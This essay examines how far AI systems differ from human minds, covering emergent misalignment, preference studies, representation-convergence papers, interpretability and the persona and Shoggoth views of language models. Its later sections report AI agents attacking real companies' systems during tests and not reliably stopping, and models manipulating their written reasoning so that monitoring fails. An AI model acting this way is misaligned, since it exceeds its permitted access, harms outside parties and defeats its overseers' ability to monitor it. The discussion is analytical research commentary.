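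Competition does not always favour intelligence either. A commenter points to ants, which flourish because evolution has fitted them closely to their surroundings. Where simple agents can copy themselves with very few resources and adopt useful tricks from one another, large numbers of them might outcompete a few clever ones. The essay's author answers that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Both seem right about the cases they have in mind, so the outcome depends on the kind of competition.

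If the essay is right, intelligence and final goals will be correlated among the agents that survive, but this should do little to reassure humans, because agents that valued only greater intelligence might have no more use for us than a paperclip-maker would. The essay lists findings that would count against its view, such as increasingly capable models keeping their original training targets through large changes in how they understand the world, or agents with narrow goals routinely beating agents that pursue intelligence.

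### Correlated preferences in trained models

Experiments on language models show how present training methods link one disposition with another, though they can't yet settle how a contest between superintelligences would turn out. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not warning the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a set of eight such questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

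In the version that *Nature* published in 2026, the rate of hostile answers reached 50 per cent in some cases. In a control experiment, the assistant wrote the same flawed code for users who had asked for it for a computer security class, and the hostile answers almost disappeared. The apparent intention behind the code therefore seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

The result tells against a picture in which engineers can change one of a model's dispositions and leave the rest alone. However, it links dispositions to *one another*, not to intelligence. If anything, it supports the possibility claim for systems at this level. The same network, with the knowledge from its original training, could be mostly helpful or fairly often hostile, and a small amount of extra training made the difference. (Whether hostile answers reveal a final goal, or only a manner of speaking, is another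 question.)

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave language models many pairs of possible outcomes and asked which one each model preferred. They used each model's answers to calculate a score for every outcome, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. More capable models made choices that fitted their scores better, with fewer circular preferences, and their scores were also more similar to one another.

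This looks like a correlation between ability and values, which critics of the thesis would predict. But the models had learned from much of the same text, and their makers had trained them to behave in similar ways. More capable models may absorb those common influences more fully. The shared values were not obviously moral truths either, since GPT-4o's choices implied that a human life was worth more in some countries than in others. Forcing a model to choose can also produce an answer even when it has no settled preference.

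Mazeika and colleagues could shift a model's preferences with further training, for example towards those of a simulated assembly of citizens, so a model of that ability could have had other preferences. A correlation between intelligence and goals among existing models is evidence about what present methods tend to produce. It could refute the claim that the two are uncorrelated, but not the claim that other combinations are possible, since a single exception would be enough to prove that claim.

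A more direct test would be to train copies of one very capable model towards many different goals, then compare how well the copies plan and solve unfamiliar problems. If the copies with odd goals all became much worse at this, that would be evidence against the claim that such goals add no extra difficulty, at least for machines built in the same way.

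## How far present AI systems are from human minds

The experiments on language models' preferences concern only one of the ways a machine can differ from humans. It can differ in its origin, its pattern of ability, its goals and its internal concepts, meaning the distinctions it uses in its computation. A machine can differ in one of these ways without differing in the others. Octopus eyes and human eyes evolved separately, yet both use a lens to focus an image onto a retina. Similarly, a language model might have a very different origin from ours and still use much the same concepts as we do.

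### A different process, fed on human material

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed". Engineers use an enormous amount of computing power to repeat a simple step that slightly adjusts the numbers inside a network. Nobody can fully describe how the resulting system works overall, and Pachocki compares the study of its parts to neuroscience. A language model differs from us in what guided its growth. But brains also grew, and nobody designed them, so being grown separates a language model more clearly from the chess programs of the 1990s than from us.

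In *The space of minds*, a November 2025 post, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy compares the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models. He also mentions differences in hardware and learning method but thinks these pressures matter most.

| | Animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Main pressure | Surviving and reproducing in a dangerous physical world | Imitating human text |
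| Further pressures | Life among allies and rivals | Rewards for solving set problems, and users' approval |
| Cost of failing at a task | Possibly death | A lower score |
| Learning | Continuous, in one body | Mostly over before anyone uses the model |

Karpathy attributes the models' uneven abilities to the consequences of failure, which are milder for a model than for an animal. An animal that hunted brilliantly but could not recognise a snake would leave few descendants, so evolution favours all-round competence. A model that miscounts the letters "r" in "strawberry", as well-known models once did, only loses a point. Pachocki adds that present methods improve abilities that are easy to measure, such as arithmetic, faster than those that are hard to measure, such as tact.

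These explanations fit the pattern that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence. But evolution also leaves gaps, wherever it never tested an animal's ancestors. People are bad at finding the longest route through a set of points, and moths circle street lamps. Karpathy's account is therefore better as an explanation of where each kind of mind has gaps than as evidence that only machines have them. Pachocki concludes that machine intelligence is "not directly comparable to human intelligence", and that a system can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing us in enough ways, even if it doesn't match us in all of them.

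Karpathy calls language models humanity's first contact with a non-animal intelligence, but he finds the contact muddled because the models have learned from so much that humans made. In an October 2025 interview quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, he says "we're not building animals" but something more like ghosts or spirits, because we train these systems to imitate what people have put on the internet. He thinks we could and should make them a bit more animal-like over time.

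Language models learn by imitating human writing, so it is hard to infer from their strange origin how much they differ from us. A plaster cast of a face forms by a process nothing like the growth of a face, yet it has the same shape, though it has no muscles or bones. If language models resemble casts, they could write much as we do and still differ completely inside, so we have to look at their internal states.

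### Measuring whether two networks agree

Huh, Cheung and colleagues at MIT claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained on different data for different purposes are becoming more alike internally, converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and the hypothesis is that a good enough learner can recover the world from either.

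To test this, researchers need to compare networks that take different inputs. Suppose a vision model processes about 1,000 photographs, and a language model processes their captions. Each model turns an input into a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a position in a space with many dimensions. The two spaces have different axes, so we compare which items are close together in each space rather than the positions themselves. For a photograph of a lighthouse, we find the ten nearest photographs in the vision model, then the ten captions nearest to the lighthouse's caption in the language model. If three of those captions belong to photographs on the first list, the lighthouse scores 0.3. The average over all the items is the *mutual nearest-neighbour* score, which would be 1 if every item had the same ten neighbours in both models.

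Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while those of the weak models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models and found that the better a language model predicted text, the more closely it matched the vision models in which items it represented as similar.

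The highest score between the two kinds of model was about 0.16, so the models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. Two unrelated models would share about 1 per cent of their neighbours by chance, because each model's ten neighbours come from roughly 1,000 items. The score is about sixteen times that level but still far from full agreement. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

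Huh and colleagues also explain why representations might converge. Few representations are good for many tasks at once, so a network that has to do more tasks has fewer to choose from. Larger networks are better at finding the best one, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. Huh and colleagues show mathematically where this leads in an idealised world. Suppose that lighthouses appear in 1 per cent of scenes and the sea in 10 per cent. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.1 per cent of scenes. If they appear together in 0.8 per cent, they do so eight times as often as they would by chance. A certain family of learners will represent things as more similar the higher this ratio is (strictly, the similarity is the ratio's logarithm, up to a constant). If photographs and sentences each recorded everything in a scene, the ratio would be the same in both, so these learners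 would arrive at the same similarities from either.

Real photographs and sentences do not record everything. No caption fully conveys a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues found that longer, more detailed captions brought language models into closer agreement with vision models, as this explanation predicts.

Two networks can represent things in similar ways without representing them as humans do. The most direct evidence of similarity to humans in the paper by Huh and colleagues concerns colour. Language models that had learned only from text represented colours in roughly the arrangement that human perception gives them, with similar shades close together. A program that learned from which colours occur together in images arrived at much the same arrangement. But Huh and colleagues warn that AI researchers often set out to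 imitate human reasoning and performance, so models could converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also expect less convergence among special-purpose systems, such as a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins.

### Neighbours, distances and chance

Larger networks can look more alike than smaller ones even when they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes this to width and depth. A wider network describes each input with more numbers, which raises the scores that measures comparing the whole arrangement of inputs give by chance. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each offer 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers offer 2,304,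 so the deeper pair has many more opportunities to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that the lighthouse's caption may end up with a photograph of a dog. They then repeat the entire comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers, and do this many times. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. They set a threshold that the shuffled scores rarely exceed, and calculate

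calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

with zero for anything below the threshold. Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a pair of large models scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.42. The large pair looks more alike before the correction. Afterwards, both pairs score about 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For a standard measure of the whole arrangement, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models were therefore closer to vision models in which items they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed them. Gröger and colleagues propose an *Aristotelian* hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods,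 which they say refines the Platonic one rather than refuting it. The main results in the 2024 paper still hold because they used the nearest-neighbour score, but the broader claim that models are approaching one complete picture of reality has lost support.

A correlation of 0.45 is weaker but not zero, and the correction itself is now disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the correction can remove a real trend when it is applied to the best match over all layers. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict this drop from features of each model alone. The trend kept its direction when they chose the layers in advance. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

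*Back into Plato's Cave* found that agreement between models about which items are nearest neighbours collapses when researchers use many more items. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the method. A photograph's ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 are the nearest 1 per cent, and might all show lighthouses. Among 100,000, they are the nearest 0.01 per cent, and might all show the same lighthouse in different weather. Models could agree about the first kind of neighbour but not the second. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in step with the number of items, agreement stayed nearly stable in the models where they tried this.

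The evidence therefore supports a real but coarse likeness between networks, at least for photographs and their captions. It is weaker evidence about minds in general, because people took the photographs, usually of things that interested them, and wrote the captions. Networks that learned only from the signals of an octopus's suckers might agree with one another just as well but share few neighbours with the networks tested here.

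### What a model can put into words

AI systems could also resemble human minds in how they are organised. Most of what happens in a human brain never reaches awareness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of the circuits that adjust your posture while you read, and contrasts them with a deliberate plan about where to go shopping, which you can describe, control and reason with. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain makes a small part of its contents available to many of its processes at once, and these are the contents we can report.

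In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have something that works like a global workspace. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a pattern of internal activity affects the words the model eventually produces, averaged over many contexts. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace* that this picks out the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it goes on to do so. If a pattern reliably makes words about Paris more likely later, the lens connects the pattern with Paris even while the model is writing about something else.

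Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, report that these patterns lie in a band of the model's intermediate layers. Both are neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. They wrote their commentary during several rounds of discussion with one of the Anthropic researchers, who revised the work partly in response. The likeness to a human workspace is functional, and concluding that the model is conscious would be a further step. Some theories of consciousness do not involve a workspace.

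The finding also provides little evidence about how human the rest of the model is. The lens detects activity that leads to human words, so whatever it finds will be at least partly expressible in human language. Pierucci and colleagues point out that the reportable patterns form one specific part of the model's activity. They see this as a concrete way to ask how much of the whole can be put into words.

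Earlier work at Anthropic shows that a model's account of its own method can be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two routes in parallel, one to estimate the rough size of the answer and the other to work out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. It needed both to get the answer. If the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

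This model is a real example of what Millière and Rathkopf had imagined, a model that can add but not by the method people use. It learned to add by one process and to explain addition by another, from text in which people describe the school method, and nothing forced the two to match. Its mistaken explanation is perhaps more human than its arithmetic, since people also give sincere but wrong explanations of their own behaviour. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among identical pairs of stockings, and the shoppers favoured the pair on the right but justified their choice by its quality.

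### Chess ideas that no human taught

If networks contain concepts that we lack, we might be able to learn them. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. Its training included no human games, so its chess concepts can't be an imitation of ours. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the program for concepts that strong players did not already have.

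Researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal states that distinguished the lines of play it chose from inferior ones it had considered. They kept a pattern only if it was both new and teachable. A pattern counted as new if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, and as teachable if another network, after training on examples of it, chose better moves in similar positions.

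Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's choices in those puzzles, and solved new puzzles based on the same patterns. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. With so few players, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts and how much from practice at this type of puzzle.

Still, the experiment gives some reason to think that people can learn a concept from a mind that never learned from people. The grandmasters studied examples without being given a definition, and then handled new examples better. Children learn what counts as a game or a joke in the same way. A concept can therefore be alien in origin without being beyond human understanding.

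There are two reasons not to generalise too far. First, the grandmasters and AlphaZero shared a board, a set of rules and the aim of winning, so the players could see that a strange move had worked. We would have no such help with a concept about something we can't perceive. Second, the researchers had thrown out the patterns that another network could not learn. This was sensible in a study of teaching, but we can't use the result to estimate how many of AlphaZero's patterns nobody could teach.

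### Searching for a distinction without a name

Pierucci and colleagues use the term *xeno-representations* for distinctions that a model makes but that no human concept adequately captures. Their counting argument doesn't show that any model has them, but they also argue that training rewards a network for any distinction that helps it predict text or complete tasks, whether or not people already make that distinction.

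One hypothetical example is a pattern that becomes active for a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music (where the harmony avoids the expected ending), an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, a late branch that changes a computer program's result, and a picture in which the main object turns out to be part of the background. We might call all of these upset expectations, but the pattern might be active for only a minority of upset expectations, a group for which we have no word and can see no rule.

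To find a real example, they propose to look for an internal structure with three properties:

- Researchers can find it again, in the same form, across a defined range of contexts.
- Changing it changes what the model goes on to compute or do.
- Attempts to say what it means give weak or shifting answers, although the structure itself stays the same.

For the second property, they recommend comparing the change with random changes of the same size, since almost any large disturbance will affect a network's output. They also want researchers to test the effect on new data, because someone who searches through thousands of structures and thousands of effects will find some striking pairs by chance. Scientists can locate, measure and intervene on a structure that passes these tests before they can say what it represents.

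The third property is the weak point. If today's researchers can't say what a structure means, it may be because no human concept fits, or because the right concept has not occurred to them yet. Biologists could have located many genes long before anyone knew what the genes did. A better test, suggested by the chess experiment, would be to show people many inputs that activate the structure and many that do not, and then ask them to sort new ones. If people learned to sort them reliably, they would have acquired the concept, even if they could not put it into words. If large numbers of people failed after long training, while other networks succeeded easily, the claim that humans cannot grasp the concept would be much stronger.

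The evidence that Pierucci and colleagues give does not establish any example of a xeno-representation. Every entry in their catalogue is hypothetical, and some would not qualify even if they were found. One is a pattern that makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a letter. It would be very odd for a model to track this, but people can describe the pattern completely in one sentence, so it is not a xeno-representation.

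They do not take the lack of examples as evidence that none exist, because most methods search for human concepts. A *probe*, for instance, is a small program trained on examples that people have labelled to detect some property in a network's internal states. Other methods compare parts of a network with a fixed list of objects, textures and colours.

This bias is a good reason not to rely on the present record, but it does not make alien distinctions more likely. Language models learn mainly from human writing, and Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect much of what the models represent to overlap with what humans represent. The convergence that Huh and colleagues describe would not settle the question, because two networks with similar representations might share a distinction that humans lack.

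Some research on animals starts from the signals instead of from human labels. Pierucci and colleagues mention TweetyBERT, a network that learned the notes, syllables and phrases of canary song from unlabelled recordings. Biologists could recognise these units. A similar method applied to a language model might find units that nobody recognises, and researchers could then apply the three criteria to them.

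### The character and whatever plays it

To judge whether a language model's goals are alien, we first need to know what the goals would belong to. A company trains a model to predict text by many different writers, then trains it to behave as a helpful assistant. According to the *persona selection model* of Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), as Pierucci and colleagues summarise it, the first stage teaches the model to simulate many characters, and the second selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, we can describe the Assistant's beliefs and goals in roughly human terms, because it is the kind of character people write about.

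On the rival Shoggoth view, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, the underlying network is itself an agent that only plays the part of the Assistant, and its own psychology could be "alien or inscrutable". Marks, Lindsey and Olah place this view at one end of a range of hypotheses and use it to ask whether the persona account leaves anything out.

People who hold either view can agree about almost everything a model ordinarily does. Sherlock Holmes wants to solve the case both in a book and on stage. The book has no goals of its own, but an actor playing Holmes also wants to be paid, and would run out of the theatre if it caught fire, whether he was playing Holmes or Hamlet. To detect an actor in a model, we should therefore look for behaviour that stays the same when the character changes and that none of the characters would explain.

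Armstrong's informal test for having a goal is whether an agent brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. Researchers could adapt it to look for an agent behind the characters a model plays, by having one model play a loyal assistant, a pirate and an idle student in the same set of tasks. Suppose all three obtained more computing time, using different means suited to each task, although nothing in the pirate's or the student's character gave them a reason to want it. That would be evidence of such an agent. A shared habit, such as using too many commas, would not be, because a habit doesn't involve finding new means when the old ones fail.

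If a network had goals of its own but played its characters well enough, its behaviour might never reveal those goals, so behaviour alone could not refute the Shoggoth view. Evidence from inside the network would help. If researchers found a structure that drove the search for computing time in every role, they could suppress it and see whether the characters otherwise stayed the same. They could also suppress the features that make up the Assistant. If the persona account is right, the Assistant's goals should then disappear too.

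Emergent misalignment fits the persona account fairly well. A model trained to write insecure code became hostile on unrelated subjects, as if the extra training had selected a malicious character. Other cases are harder to interpret. In 2026 Anthropic investigated incidents in which testers had told Claude models that they were working in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error let the models reach real companies' systems. Pierucci and colleagues report that Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite a good deal of evidence that it had reached the real internet. When the investigators made it clearer that the environment was real, the model did not reliably stop its attacks. Another model decided that it was dealing with a simulated copy of the entire internet. The investigators also examined the models' internal states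 and found weak evidence that some of the models' statements were more confident than those states warranted. Anthropic warned against inferring what Claude believed from what it wrote.

Pachocki, who works for a competitor, probably has these incidents in mind when he describes a weakness of safety methods that rely on a model's good character. He argues that if developers train a well-behaved model hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to adapt its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the objective. People can reason this way too. For example, a demolition contractor who is behind schedule may persuade himself that a building is empty. The persona account can therefore treat the behaviour as a human failing in the character, while the Shoggoth view can treat it as an agent using the character as a cover.

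There is also a possibility between the two. Karpathy suggests that training with rewards gives models an urge to guess what task they are facing and collect its reward. Such an urge could distort whichever character the model is playing without belonging to any character or amounting to a second agent with its own beliefs and plans. The test with several roles could partly distinguish these possibilities, because a bare urge should appear mostly in tasks that resemble training, while an agent's goals should also affect what the model does elsewhere.

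Pachocki gives another example of goals that do not generalise as their makers intended. During an evaluation in 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. The incident shows a failure to generalise, but it does not show that the goals behind it were alien. We would expect someone brought up not to deceive people to have doubts about breaking into their computers as well, but human principles can also fail to generalise, as when people who would never lie to a customer cheat on their taxes.

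OpenAI has mainly studied such cases by reading the reasoning that its models write out before they act. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing anything down. The less a model has to write, the more choosing between the two views will depend on examining its internal states.
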